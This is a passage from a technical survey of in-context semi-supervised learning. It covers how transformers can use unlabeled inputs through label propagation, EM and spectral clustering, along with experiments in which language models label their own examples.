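| One at (1, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) | −0.06 | negative |
| One at (1, 0), one at (−1, 0) | (2.4, 1.6) | 0.24 | positive |
| Two at (1, 0), two at (−1, 0) | (3.6, 1.6) | 0.84 | positive |
| Two at (0, 1), two at (0, −1) | (1.2, 4.8) | −2.28 | negative |

If the points are a fair sample from two clusters, one on the left and one on the right, "positive" is the better answer because the query lies on the same side as the labeled example. But if someone placed the points there deliberately, the same calculation may give the wrong answer. The attacks discussed later are based on this idea.

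Li and colleagues compare label propagation to expectation-maximization. The model estimates the class direction from the current labels, uses it to revise the labels, and repeats. The match is inexact because expectation-maximization would give each unlabeled input a probability and leave the known labels alone. Label propagation can produce numbers of any size and also changes the known labels, as when 1 became 2 in the example.

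### Feature propagation and the effect of depth

A layer can also leave the labels alone and update the inputs. In feature propagation, every input, including the query, becomes a sum of the inputs in the prompt, weighted by similarity:

$$X \;\leftarrow\; XX^\top X, \qquad x^\top \;\leftarrow\; x^\top X^\top X$$

In both procedures the final score has the form

$$x^\top A\,X^\top y, \qquad A = a_0 I + a_1 X^\top X + a_2 (X^\top X)^2 + \dots$$

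The unlabeled inputs now appear in A, between the query and the labels. A single layer could not form this product of unlabeled inputs and labels.

Higher powers are useful because multiplying a vector by $X^\top X$ turns it toward the direction in which the inputs spread out most. In the example, the labeled point lies at 53° to the horizontal. Multiplying it by $X^\top X$ once brings it to 15°, and doing so twice brings it to 8°. Further multiplications bring it closer to a limit of about 7°, which is not 0° because the labeled point is itself one of the five inputs.

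Label propagation adds one power per layer. Feature propagation is much faster, because each update multiplies three copies of the current inputs together. After one update the inputs contain three factors of X, after two updates nine, and after three updates 27. The highest power of $X^\top X$ in the score therefore grows exponentially with depth:

| Layers | Label propagation | Feature propagation | Both together |
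|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 120 |
| L | L − 1 | 3^(L−1) − 1 | (3^L − 3)/2 |

The 121 coefficients in a five-layer model can't all vary independently, though. In this construction each layer has about two adjustable constants, so the coefficients of an L-layer model depend on at most 2L numbers, or ten for five layers. Li and colleagues also show that a single layer can replace several if the model runs it repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input.

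### What unlimited unlabeled inputs can achieve

Theorem 2 asks which A is best if we start from the labeled average μ̂ and answer sgn(x · Aμ̂). The best choice is $\mu\mu^\top$. This matrix projects μ̂ onto the line through μ and −μ, and so discards everything about it except its side and its length, of which only the side affects the answer. With m labeled examples, the error is

$$Q\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right) - 2\,Q\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) Q\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right)$$

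where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The formula is the probability that exactly one of two things goes wrong. Either noise carries the query over to the other class's side, with probability Q(1/σ), or the labels point to the wrong end of the line, with probability Q(√m/σ). If both happen, the errors cancel.

By Theorem 3, a model with two or more layers can make exactly these predictions given infinitely many inputs. With n inputs, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is $X^\top X/n$, which approaches $\mu\mu^\top + \sigma^2 I$ as n grows. One step of label propagation can subtract $\sigma^2 I$, which leaves the best A. The constant c in that step depends on n and σ, so this construction is tuned to one prompt length and noise level.

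Unlabeled inputs thus determine the line on which the two classes lie. However many there are, they can't determine which end of the line is positive without labels, because $\mu\mu^\top$ is the same for μ and −μ. With no labels, the formula gives an error of 50%.

At σ = 1, even someone who knew μ would get 15.9% of queries wrong. The table compares two predictors. The middle column gives the error from Theorem 1's exact formula in ten dimensions, and the last column gives the error from the formula above, which doesn't depend on the dimension.

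| Labels | Error of the best single layer | Error with unlimited unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 39% | 26.7% |
| 4 | about 30% | 17.4% |
| 10 | about 24% | 15.9% |

Once the line is known, a few labels are enough to determine which way μ points along it. A single layer has to estimate all ten coordinates of μ from the same few labeled examples.

Theorem 4 covers a finite number of inputs. If there are at least 8dσ² labels and n is sufficiently large compared with d, the error of the best model with two or more layers is at most

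$$Q\!\left(\frac{1 - C\sqrt{d/n}}{\sigma}\right) + e^{-d}$$

for some constant C. The bound approaches the floor as n grows, apart from the tiny last term. But at d = 10 and σ = 1 it requires 80 labels, and with 80 labels the best single layer already has an error of only about 17.2%. In that setting, the guarantee starts to apply where unlabeled inputs have at most 1.3 percentage points left to contribute. For the cases in which they would matter most, those with few labels, the evidence comes from Theorem 3's infinite limit and from experiments.

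### What trained models did

Theorem 3 shows only that suitable weights exist, so Li and colleagues trained models with one, two and five layers of linear attention to see whether ordinary training produces such weights. They used ten dimensions and σ = 1.

With ten labels, adding up to about 10,000 unlabeled inputs had no effect on the single-layer model but improved the models with two and five layers. With 10,000 inputs, the error of both deeper models closely matched the formula for unlimited unlabeled data. According to the formulas, this is a drop in error from about 24% to 15.9%. Going from two layers to five helped much less than going from one to two. These results are the best of ten training runs for each model, so a typical run could do worse.

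To find out what the deeper models compute, Li and colleagues compared them with an estimator that they built by hand:

$$\alpha\,\hat\mu + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{X^\top X}{n} - \sigma^2 I\right)^{k}\hat\mu$$

The weight α controls how much the estimate relies on the labels alone. With very large k, this estimator amounts to finding the direction of greatest spread, and the five-layer model performed almost the same as that version. The two-layer model did better than the version with k = 1, as expected, because it can use higher powers.

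The best α was near zero when labels were few, and it rose roughly in line with the number of labels, reaching 1 when every input had one. With the number of labels fixed at ten, it started at 1 and fell as unlabeled inputs were added. A weight near zero doesn't make the labels irrelevant, because the second term also starts from μ̂ and takes its sign from it. It does mean that the unlabeled inputs determine almost everything else about the direction. (Li and colleagues measured this weight in their own estimator, not inside the trained models.)

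In the same experiments, softmax attention did somewhat worse than linear attention at equal depth. A single softmax layer fell short of the best label-only rule even when all 50 inputs had labels. A five-layer transformer with the usual additional components, including the small networks that process each position separately, did best. So the benefit of unlabeled inputs isn't limited to linear attention. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* found a similar benefit in trained softmax models, which updated inputs and labels together. With eight labels, adding unlabeled inputs raised their accuracy from about 75% to over 80%.

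### Tests on real tables

Li and colleagues also tried the idea on real data with TabPFN-v2, a transformer trained to fill in a missing column of a table from the other rows in its prompt. They gave it ten labeled and ten unlabeled rows. In each round, the model predicted labels for the unlabeled rows, and the program put those rows back into the prompt with the predicted labels. After up to five rounds, the program kept the version whose predicted labels had the highest confidence.

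Mean accuracy over 17 data sets rose from 68.84% to 73.21%. Accuracy fell on two of them, by 1.1 and 0.3 percentage points. Because the program writes pseudo-labels into the prompt, this test doesn't show that TabPFN uses unlabeled rows on its own in a single pass.

Some of the average improvement may come from pseudo-labels pushing the model toward the more common class, and not from any structure in the unlabeled rows. The four largest improvements were all on tables in which one class is much more common than the other. On all four, the model did worse, even after looping, than a rule that always picks the more common class. On one of them, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 92.8%, but that rule would have scored 94.6%. Of the five tables with classes of nearly equal size, four gained less than half a point and one gained 5.8 points.

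Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) provide the missing single-pass test in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They study transformers that learn from simulated tables, including TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They prove that the simulations commonly used for training link the inputs to the labeling rule, which is the link in Seeger's condition. A model trained perfectly on such tables should therefore treat even the query as evidence about the rule. But TabPFN and TabICL prevent the rows they are predicting from attending to one another, so other unlabeled rows cannot contribute directly to a prediction.

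Kobialka and colleagues kept that restriction but trained a version of TabICL that also takes a separate set of unlabeled rows, which every other row can attend to. Each of these extra rows has a special marker in place of its label, and the model predicts in one pass, with no pseudo-labels in the prompt. On 150 data sets, with 16 to 96 labeled rows and two to ten times as many unlabeled ones, it was 0.63 percentage points more accurate than a matching model that saw only the labeled rows. It did better on 81% of the data sets.

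As a control, they shuffled each column of the unlabeled rows separately, which keeps the values in each column but destroys the relations between columns. The gain disappeared, so the model was evidently using how the columns vary together, not just the extra rows or the range of values in them. The effect is small, however. Giving the model the true labels of the extra rows raised accuracy by 5.18 points, about eight times as much.

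In this study, looping by adding confident pseudo-labels to TabICL's prompt lowered accuracy by 0.33 points. Kobialka and colleagues added only predictions above a confidence threshold and treated them as certain, while Li and colleagues used graded labels. The models and data sets also differed, so we can't tell from these studies which difference matters.

### How far this is from a language model

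Researchers have used linear attention in this way before. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that, on simple regression problems, a trained layer of linear attention performed identically to one step of gradient descent, a standard method for reducing a model's error. Results from linear attention can also hold for more realistic models. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives its predictions for regression from linear attention and supports them with experiments on full nonlinear transformers. However, *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that such accounts depart from the softmax attention of practical transformers and assume that each token contains both an input and its label.

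That assumption matters especially for unlabeled inputs. In the proofs, a missing label is a 0 in a known place, whereas an unsorted customer message in a language model's prompt is many tokens long and has no empty slot for its category. The model would first have to form a single representation of the message and recognize that the category is missing.

Most language models also let each position attend only to earlier ones, whereas Li and colleagues let all the inputs attend to one another. In the worked example, the order of the inputs would matter under this restriction. If the four unlabeled points come after the labeled example, label propagation still gives 0.84. If they come before it, they can't attend to it, so their labels stay at 0 and the score is −0.36. Feature propagation would give a positive answer in either order, so a restricted model could still use early unlabeled inputs,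 but through feature propagation instead of label propagation.

Liu and Yang describe the analysis by Li and colleagues as limited to linear attention, two classes, and an unlimited number of unlabeled inputs. Theorem 4 is a weak exception to the last limit, for the reason given above. Liu and Yang treat softmax attention and several classes. Fan and colleagues study how transformers learn a representation of the inputs from unlabeled context.

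The Gaussian clusters are probably the most favorable assumption. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the inputs always spread out most along μ, the direction that separates the classes. If the noise had a variance above 1 + σ² in some irrelevant direction, repeated multiplication by $X^\top X$ would turn the estimate toward that direction. The model would then fail as the two-cluster classifier did when it separated customer messages by language instead of topic.

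## Transformers that cluster unlabeled inputs while they predict

A layer can use softmax attention weights as probabilities, which suits expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing each input's class and re-estimating the classes. Liu and Yang build a four-layer transformer that runs a version of EM on its prompt. Fan and colleagues build a transformer that groups inputs through a network of near neighbors. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* instead works out what already trained transformers compute.

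### EM as a chain of reasoning steps

In Liu and Yang's task there are C classes, and the inputs of each class scatter around a mean with equal noise in every direction. The prompt holds N labeled examples and M unlabeled inputs. The model has to label all M of them, so each one is a query and also context for the others. The prompt is a table of numbers with one column per item:

| | Labeled examples | Unlabeled inputs | Reasoning columns, one per class |
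|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x | x | 0 |
| Label | y | 0 | 0 |
| Working space | mark for "labeled" | mark for "unlabeled", room for class probabilities | name of the class, its estimated mean (at first 0) |

At each step, the transformer reads the whole prompt and appends C columns containing a revised mean for every class. It then runs again on the longer prompt. Liu and Yang call this chain-of-thought prompting, although the columns contain vectors rather than words. After the last step, each unlabeled input gets the label of the class with the nearest mean.

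The first estimate comes from the labeled examples:

$$\hat\mu_i^{(1)}=\frac{C}{N}\sum_{\text{labeled } j \text{ in class } i} x_j$$

Every later step uses only the unlabeled inputs:

$$\hat\mu_i^{(t+1)}=\hat\mu_i^{(t)}+\frac{\eta_t}{M}\sum_{\text{unlabeled } j} p_{ij}\left(x_j-\hat\mu_i^{(t)}\right),\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_j-\hat\mu_i^{(t)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_c e^{-\lVert x_j-\hat\mu_c^{(t)}\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

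Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability, given the current means, that input j belongs to class i. Each mean moves toward the unlabeled inputs in proportion to these probabilities. Textbook EM would move it all the way to their weighted average, whereas this version takes a partial step whose size $\eta_t$ shrinks over time. (The exact construction also gives a little weight to older estimates of the means.)

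The first layer computes the probabilities with softmax attention. The second and third move the means with linear attention. The fourth computes the starting means from the labeled examples, using attention that sets negative scores to zero. The score for an example of the right class is 1 minus the step number, counting from zero, so this layer contributes only at the first step.

### What it means that labels enter only once

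After the first step, the labels matter only through where the means started. Take the number line again, with a black example at 0, a white one at 10 and the query at 6, and let the noise have standard deviation 1. Now add unlabeled inputs at 4, 5, 16, 17 and 18. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each step moves the means all the way to the weighted averages:

| | Black mean | White mean | Boundary | Answer at 6 |
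|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the labels | 0 | 10 | 5 | white |
| One step later | 4.3 | 13.2 | 8.8 | black |
| Two steps later | 5 | 17 | 11 | black |

The query's predicted color changes, and the boundary ends up beyond 10, so the final rule would classify the labeled white example as black. If the two labeled examples had stayed in the averages throughout, as they do in ordinary semi-supervised EM, the boundary would have settled at 9.5. But keeping them in gives only weak protection against this error, because with ten copies of each unlabeled input the boundary would still have settled at about 10.8.

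In Liu and Yang's version, duplicating every unlabeled input changes nothing, because the update divides by the number of unlabeled inputs, M. These inputs affect the update only through their distribution, so a larger representative sample helps only because it reflects the underlying distribution more accurately. The labels still determine which class each cluster represents.

The first formula also has a weakness when labels are few. It divides by the expected number of examples per class, N/C, rather than the actual number. With five labels spread at random over three classes, some class has no example in 38% of prompts, and its estimated mean starts at zero regardless of where its inputs are.

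### The error rate and the training result

If the conditions of the theorem hold, then with probability at least 1 − ε the squared error of the estimated means is at most

$$c\,\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N+\sqrt[4]{M}}$$

for some constant c, after at least $\sqrt[4]{M}$ steps. From this Liu and Yang derive a bound on the excess risk, which is the error rate above that of someone who knows the true means. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N+\mathrm{poly}(M)}$, where poly(M) stands for some power of M. A classifier that uses only the labels can't do better than order $1/\sqrt N$ in the worst case.

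Because the bound on the means uses the fourth root of the number of unlabeled inputs, 10,000 of them count only as much as 10 labeled examples, and 100 million count as much as 100. Unlabeled inputs may help more in practice, since this is only an upper bound on the error.

The theorem also requires N to be at least a constant times log(1/ε), so for a fixed number of labels, some chance of failure remains however large M becomes. This makes sense because if the labels place the starting means near the wrong clusters, later steps will refine the wrong assignment.

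Liu and Yang also prove that training can complete the construction, but little is left to learn. They set the last three layers by hand and freeze them. They train the model to match the class probabilities at each step of a reference EM run, and at each step they give it that run's means instead of its own. Under these conditions, one matrix in the first layer converges to the inverse of the noise covariance, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. Since the noise is equal in all directions, that inverse depends on a single number, the noise level. The result doesn't show that a transformer would learn EM if it were trained only to predict labels.

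Their experiment used three classes in three dimensions, five labeled examples, five reasoning steps, and a noise variance of 0.7 or 1.5. The model was trained for 15,000 iterations, with 64 new prompts per iteration. It estimated the means better and labeled more inputs correctly with 10 unlabeled inputs than with one, and better still with 20. The additional inputs helped more at the lower noise level, where the clusters are easier to see.

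The case M = 1 is a good control for accuracy. The only unlabeled input is the query, which moves every mean toward it and moves the nearest one most. As long as the steps are not too large, the nearest mean stays the nearest, so the answer is the same as with the labels alone. Any change in the answer at M = 10 therefore comes from the other unlabeled inputs. M = 1 is a weaker control for comparing estimated means, because the shift toward the query can make those estimates worse.

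A transformer can run EM without labels. *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering* (2025) designs attention layers for both the expectation and maximization steps, and *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms* (2025) constructs a transformer that approximates EM on mixtures of Gaussians.

### Grouping inputs by their neighbors

EM looks for round clusters, which is the wrong shape for many kinds of data. Fan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which follows chains of neighbors instead. It begins by giving each pair of inputs a similarity that falls off quickly with distance:

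$$A_{ij}=e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2h}$$

These similarities define a graph with the inputs as its nodes. The method then assigns a number $v_i$ to each input so that similar inputs get similar numbers, by keeping the sum of $A_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$ over all pairs small. Giving every input the same number would be a trivial solution. The best nontrivial solutions are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. These eigenvectors serve as new coordinates for the inputs.

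Consider the number line with uncolored points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 and the query at 6. With h = 1, the first nontrivial eigenvector is about −0.2 at every point from 0 to 6 and about 0.6 at 9 and 10. The query has almost the same value as the black example, so it is classified as black.

EM gives the opposite answer on the same points. With a standard deviation of 1, Liu and Yang's rule converges to means of about 2.6 and 6.7 and a boundary near 4.7, so it classifies the query as white. The two methods make different versions of the cluster assumption, and the labels here aren't enough to tell which is right. To predict how unlabeled context will affect a transformer's decisions, we therefore have to specify which algorithm the transformer runs.

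Fan and colleagues prove that attention can perform both parts of the spectral calculation. A single layer whose scores depend on distance produces the similarities, scaled to add up to one. Layers of linear attention then find the eigenvectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies by a matrix, as label propagation does, and rescales the result each time. The model keeps four eigenvector coordinates per input.

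A second stage fits the labels by gradient descent. Each labeled example changes every input's score by an amount that depends on how wrong the example's own prediction is and how close the input is to it in the new coordinates. The unlabeled inputs therefore determine which labeled examples the query is close to before any label is used. If the grouping is misleading, the second stage cannot correct it and can only fit the labels as well as the grouping allows.

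The two stages form one network, which Fan and colleagues train only to predict the missing labels. On inputs from a 15-dimensional combination of five curved shapes, with three of 100 points labeled, the full model, which repeats the first stage's calculation, reached 66.3% accuracy. A version that made a single pass through the first stage reached 53.4%.

### Tests on images

Fan and colleagues then ran tests on real photographs from ImageNet100, which has 100 categories. Each task contains 50 images from each of two random categories, represented by features from an existing vision network, and only three of the 100 images have labels. They compared the purpose-built model, which has about 11,000 parameters, with a standard two-layer transformer that has 1.4 million.

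The standard transformer did poorly when trained on few tasks. At about 1,200 tasks, its accuracy jumped and its internal representation began to separate the two categories much more sharply. The purpose-built model learned from fewer tasks, but the two models eventually performed about equally well.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the standard transformer learned a representation like the spectral one. After 5,000 training tasks, an image's nearest neighbors in the standard transformer's representation overlapped by 27% with its neighbors in the eigenvector coordinates, compared with 30% for the purpose-built model. This similarity doesn't identify the algorithm. All the tasks draw on the same 100 categories, so the standard transformer could have learned during training which features distinguish them. This would raise its accuracy and sharpen its separation of the categories even if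 it ignored the unlabeled images. A run without those images would have tested this possibility.

Another experiment used image sequences. An image generator produced 100 frames that gradually turn one picture into another, and the task was to tell the first 50 frames from the last 50, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A model trained only on points from simple geometric shapes classified about 77% of frames correctly when 15% of them had labels, and more than 62% when 3% did.

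These figures come from the main text. The appendix gives lower ones, 52–60% with three labels and 58–75% with 21, for models trained on different mixtures of shapes. The researchers also rescaled the pixel values by hand so that distances between images would match those in the geometric training data. Some transfer from shapes to images seems real, but its size is uncertain.

Transfer between the shapes is harder to interpret. On a flat torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), models trained on other shapes scored 97% with 3, 21 or 39 labels. But by the stated definition, the positive class is a disk that covers only 2% of the surface, so a rule that always answers "outside" would also score 97%.

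### A rule read from trained weights

Liu and Yang start from a known algorithm, as do Fan and colleagues. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* instead trains softmax transformers to predict labels and then tries to recover the algorithm from their weights. The weights of an ordinary trained model look disordered, partly because a network can store the same calculation in many equivalent coordinate systems. To remove this freedom, the researchers randomly shuffled the coordinates of the inputs and the labels at every layer during training. The resulting models made nearly the same predictions as ordinary ones, but their weights followed a simple pattern that four numbers per layer can describe.

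With X for the inputs in the context and Y for their labels, each layer performs the update

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha XX^\top+\gamma YY^\top\right),\qquad X\leftarrow X+\alpha' AX,\qquad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma' AY$$

The model first subtracts each label vector's average across the classes. Every input attends to inputs that resemble it or share its label, then moves in the direction of their average and takes on some of their labels. The query does the same, but other inputs can't attend to it. On fully labeled prompts, the short formula for these steps reproduced the predictions of ordinary transformers well ($R^2$ about 0.9).

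At first the query has no label, so the label term in its attention is zero and its attention depends only on geometry. Once the query has picked up a slight lean toward one class, the label term directs more of its attention to inputs of that class, which strengthens the lean.

Suppose the query's similarity is 1.0 to a class A example and 0.8 to a class B example. With α = 1, the attention splits 55% to 45%. With γ = 5 and γ′ = 0.1, the values from one of the study's simulations, the resulting difference in labels raises A's lead in similarity from 0.2 to about 0.25 in the next layer, even before the inputs move. Unlabeled inputs can therefore most easily affect the prediction in the early layers. If they shift a nearly balanced query toward one class there, later layers can turn that small shift into a confident answer.

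The study proves that this growth is exponential under strict conditions. Every input of the correct class must be more similar to the query than any input of another class is, so a nearest-neighbor rule would already classify the query correctly. The theorem also assumes that the context inputs have labels. It explains how the model amplifies an answer, but not how unlabeled inputs help to find one.

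The evidence for that is the gain in accuracy already mentioned, which came from adding up to 120 unlabeled inputs to eight labeled examples. As a control, the researchers replaced the unlabeled inputs with random noise from a standard bell curve. The real inputs differ from this noise only in that each is shifted by half a unit in the direction of its class. With noise, the transformer did no better than a linear classifier trained only on the labeled examples. The gain must therefore come from the shift, since extra inputs alone didn't produce it.

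In simulations, the extracted rule separated concentric rings, but the researchers found no settings that let it reliably separate two interleaved spirals. The models lack the small per-position networks and multiple attention heads of a normal transformer.

### From these models to language models

The studies support three different claims: that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, and that a trained model really works this way.

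| | Suitable weights exist | Training finds them | A trained model works this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang | Proved | Proved for one matrix, with EM as the training target | Accuracy rises with more unlabeled inputs |
| Fan and colleagues | Proved for the spectral stage | Shown by experiment, in a purpose-built network | Partial resemblance in a standard transformer |
| *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* | Follows from the extracted rule | Shown by experiment, from labels alone | Read from the weights and supported by a noise control |

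Suitable weights probably exist for large pretrained language models, which have many layers of softmax attention and can write down intermediate results. But the training proofs don't apply to them, because the models are trained mostly to predict text, not to label the items in a prompt. The most important missing evidence is an observation of a pretrained model grouping the unlabeled items in its prompt and then using the groups to answer a query.

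There is evidence that models group their inputs. In a task from *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", the prompt is a list of familiar words that trace a random walk on a hidden grid or ring. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) uses the same task and finds that the model's internal vectors for neighboring words can become more alike, although for some models and layouts the effect appears early and then fades. It also concludes that models struggle to use these representations. If the query is the next word, however, these prompts are not unlabeled, because every step of the walk is a solved example.

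Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of unlabeled points, written as numbers, and told it to sort them into a stated number of clusters. In the middle layers, points attended more to earlier points from their own cluster. Spectral clustering on these attention weights, using the best choice of layers, recovered the clusters with 85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the model's written answers.

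The prompt asked for clusters, so this doesn't show that the model would group the items while doing some other task. The attention from the cluster labels in its answer back to the points also didn't show this grouping until Wang and colleagues trained the model further on about 100,000 clustering problems. That training raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 64% to 98% on three nearly bell-shaped clusters in three dimensions.

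## Experiments with language models given inputs without answers

The simplest way to test whether a pretrained language model uses unlabeled inputs is to compare its answers with and without them in the prompt. Experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results. The large gains come from a different procedure, in which the model first answers the unlabeled inputs and its answers are then added to the prompt.

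### Prompts with bare inputs

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) removed the labels from prompts with 16 labeled examples. They tested GPT-J, which was trained only to continue text, and MetaICL, a smaller model with extra training in learning from examples. On nine classification and multiple-choice data sets, the models did about as well with the unlabeled inputs as with no examples, or worse. The format is a likely reason, since a list of 16 movie reviews without verdicts most naturally continues with another review rather than a verdict.

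To measure the effect of the inputs, Min and colleagues replaced them with random sentences from another source while keeping the labels and format. Accuracy fell by 3–16 percentage points in three of the four combinations of model and method. They also tested prompts that kept the original inputs but replaced each label with a random English word. Under the usual method, which picks the label most likely to follow the query's text, random words did 5–16 points worse than random labels from the task. Under the "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, prompts with random words kept 75–87% of the gain from correctly labeled examples.

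The difference makes sense because the channel method has the model predict the query's text, and similar texts help with that. So the inputs helped even without correct answers, but only when each came with a word in place of its label.

The paper is better known for finding that random labels lower performance by only 0–5 points compared with correct ones, which suggested that models hardly learn from the labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed this in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, using newer models and measuring the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. With LLaMA-2-70B, random labels lowered that probability on all nine tasks; on movie reviews, its geometric mean fell by about 40%. Kossen and colleagues point out that the earlier study used mostly small models and at most 16 examples in its main tests, while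 the harm from random labels grows with model size and the number of examples.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of example audio clips for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models still answered in the right format, and the paper concludes that they mostly learn the format and the set of possible labels. Transcription got worse, since a transcript can't be guessed from a list of options. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) separates texts from labels more cleanly by keeping the example texts fixed and changing only their labels, so the texts alone can't explain a shift toward the new labels. Both studies change the labels instead of removing them, so they provide little evidence about the effect of inputs without labels.

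Lampinen and colleagues, citing Agarwal and others, report that showing a model problems without solutions can help substantially. In *MAPLE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash unlabeled examples for questions about dates and graduate-level science. They described the improvement as "marginal and unstable" compared with that from labeled examples.

### Answering many inputs together

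Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, start from the idea that a model should choose its answers to a whole set of inputs together. They look for the answers with the highest joint probability, which they define as

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_M\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)=\prod_{m=1}^{M} p\big(y_m\mid x_m,\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i<m}\big)$$

Each factor is the probability of one answer when the prompt contains the earlier inputs and their answers. Under the ordinary rules of probability, every factor would also depend on the later inputs, which have no answers yet. This definition leaves them out, so the query is the only unlabeled input in the prompt. The other inputs affect an answer only through their pseudo-labels.

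Searching all combinations of answers is impossible for large sets, so Gadetsky and colleagues approximate the search. Their in-context version leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. The model answers every question separately.
2. For each question, a program draws other questions at random and puts them in the prompt with their current answers. The model then answers the question again.
3. The program usually repeats this with five different draws and takes a majority vote.
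4. The new answers replace the old ones, and the process starts again from step 2, for five rounds in most experiments.

The loop resembles the EM algorithm that Liu and Yang built into a small transformer, but here a program outside the model passes the answers from one round to the next. The final set of questions and answers then serves as examples for new test questions.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems and MMLU-Pro of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

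| Model and task | No examples | Own answers in the prompt | Correct answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.5 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro | 37.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of 13 language tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, movie reviews | 68.6 | 54.3 | 61.0 |

The 39-point gain in the first row came from a prompt that included worked solutions as well as unlabeled questions. The model had written the solutions, and the program had filtered out badly formatted ones. Some of the gain may come from showing the model how to lay out a solution and state a final answer. The comparisons don't include a prompt with the same questions and no solutions, which would have shown how much the questions contributed.

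The last column suggests that when correct examples help a model, its own answers usually help almost as much. Its own answers also hurt when correct examples do, as with the smallest Llama model on movie reviews. Gadetsky and colleagues accordingly expect gains only for models that can already learn from labeled examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B must already have had most of the required mathematical skill, since the procedure gave it no new facts about mathematics.

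This doesn't contradict Seeger's argument that a learner gains no information from its own guesses. That argument applies to a learner that already makes the best use of what it knows, which a language model answering a single question may not do.

### Why the answers can collapse

Maximizing the joint probability has an unwanted solution in which every input gets the same answer, because after many examples labeled "positive", a model gives "positive" a high probability whatever the next input is.

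Suppose that 16 reviews have the correct labels and the model gives each label a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If all 16 get the label "positive", the first might have a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.95. The average is then

$$\frac{\ln 0.5+15\ln 0.95}{16}\approx -0.09$$

This is higher, so a search for the most probable set of answers would choose the useless one.

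Gadetsky and colleagues had to guard against this in the second version of their method, which trains the model's weights to increase the joint probability. They added a reward for varied answers equal to ten times the entropy of the average answer distribution. With two labels, the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if the model uses both equally and 0 if it uses only one, so the reward easily outweighs the advantage of giving every input the same label. In the in-context version, the program balances the pseudo-labels when it draws examples.

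Both remedies push the model toward using each label equally often. That suited the language tests because the researchers had balanced the classes in those data sets too. If only 2% of messages were fraudulent, the same remedies would push the model toward labeling too many as fraudulent.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that trains models on labels they generate themselves. It produced an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed comparably to a version trained with human supervision. The method isn't in-context learning, because it changes the model's weights, but it also improves a model without outside answers.

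### Hundreds of self-labeled examples

Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, asked how far a model's own labels can replace human ones in long prompts. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 16 correctly labeled examples, then had each model label a large pool of inputs and output a confidence level for each label. They added the inputs with the most confident labels to the prompt, along with the original 16 examples.

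With this filter, both models did at least as well on all 16 data sets as they did with the 16 correct examples alone. Without it, they did worse than that baseline in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and data set. The unfiltered prompts contained inputs from the same pools, so extra inputs alone can't explain the filter's results. The filter may help by removing wrong labels or by selecting inputs that make clearer examples, but this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

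Performance typically peaked at 500–1,000 self-labeled examples for classification and 100–200 for translation, then declined. To test whether prompt length caused the decline, Gu and colleagues used correct labels throughout. Performance then kept rising past the earlier peak, which suggests that accumulated labeling errors caused the decline.

Another experiment started with no correct labels. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 78% on bank customers' requests and from 40% to 65% on the date questions. The average relative improvement across all 16 data sets was 11.4%, and the date questions account for a third of it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best number of examples for each task and the tests had 200 items or fewer. There was also some chance variation between runs.

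Errors in pseudo-labels can reinforce one another. When Gu and colleagues used earlier pseudo-labels to help produce later ones, they found that always choosing inputs similar to those already labeled made the examples too uniform and biased the predictions, so they chose at least half of each new batch for diversity. Chen and colleagues found that adding more randomly chosen pseudo-labeled science questions to 20 labeled ones lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, from 36.2% with 20 additions to 33.1% with 100.

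### Words that favor one label

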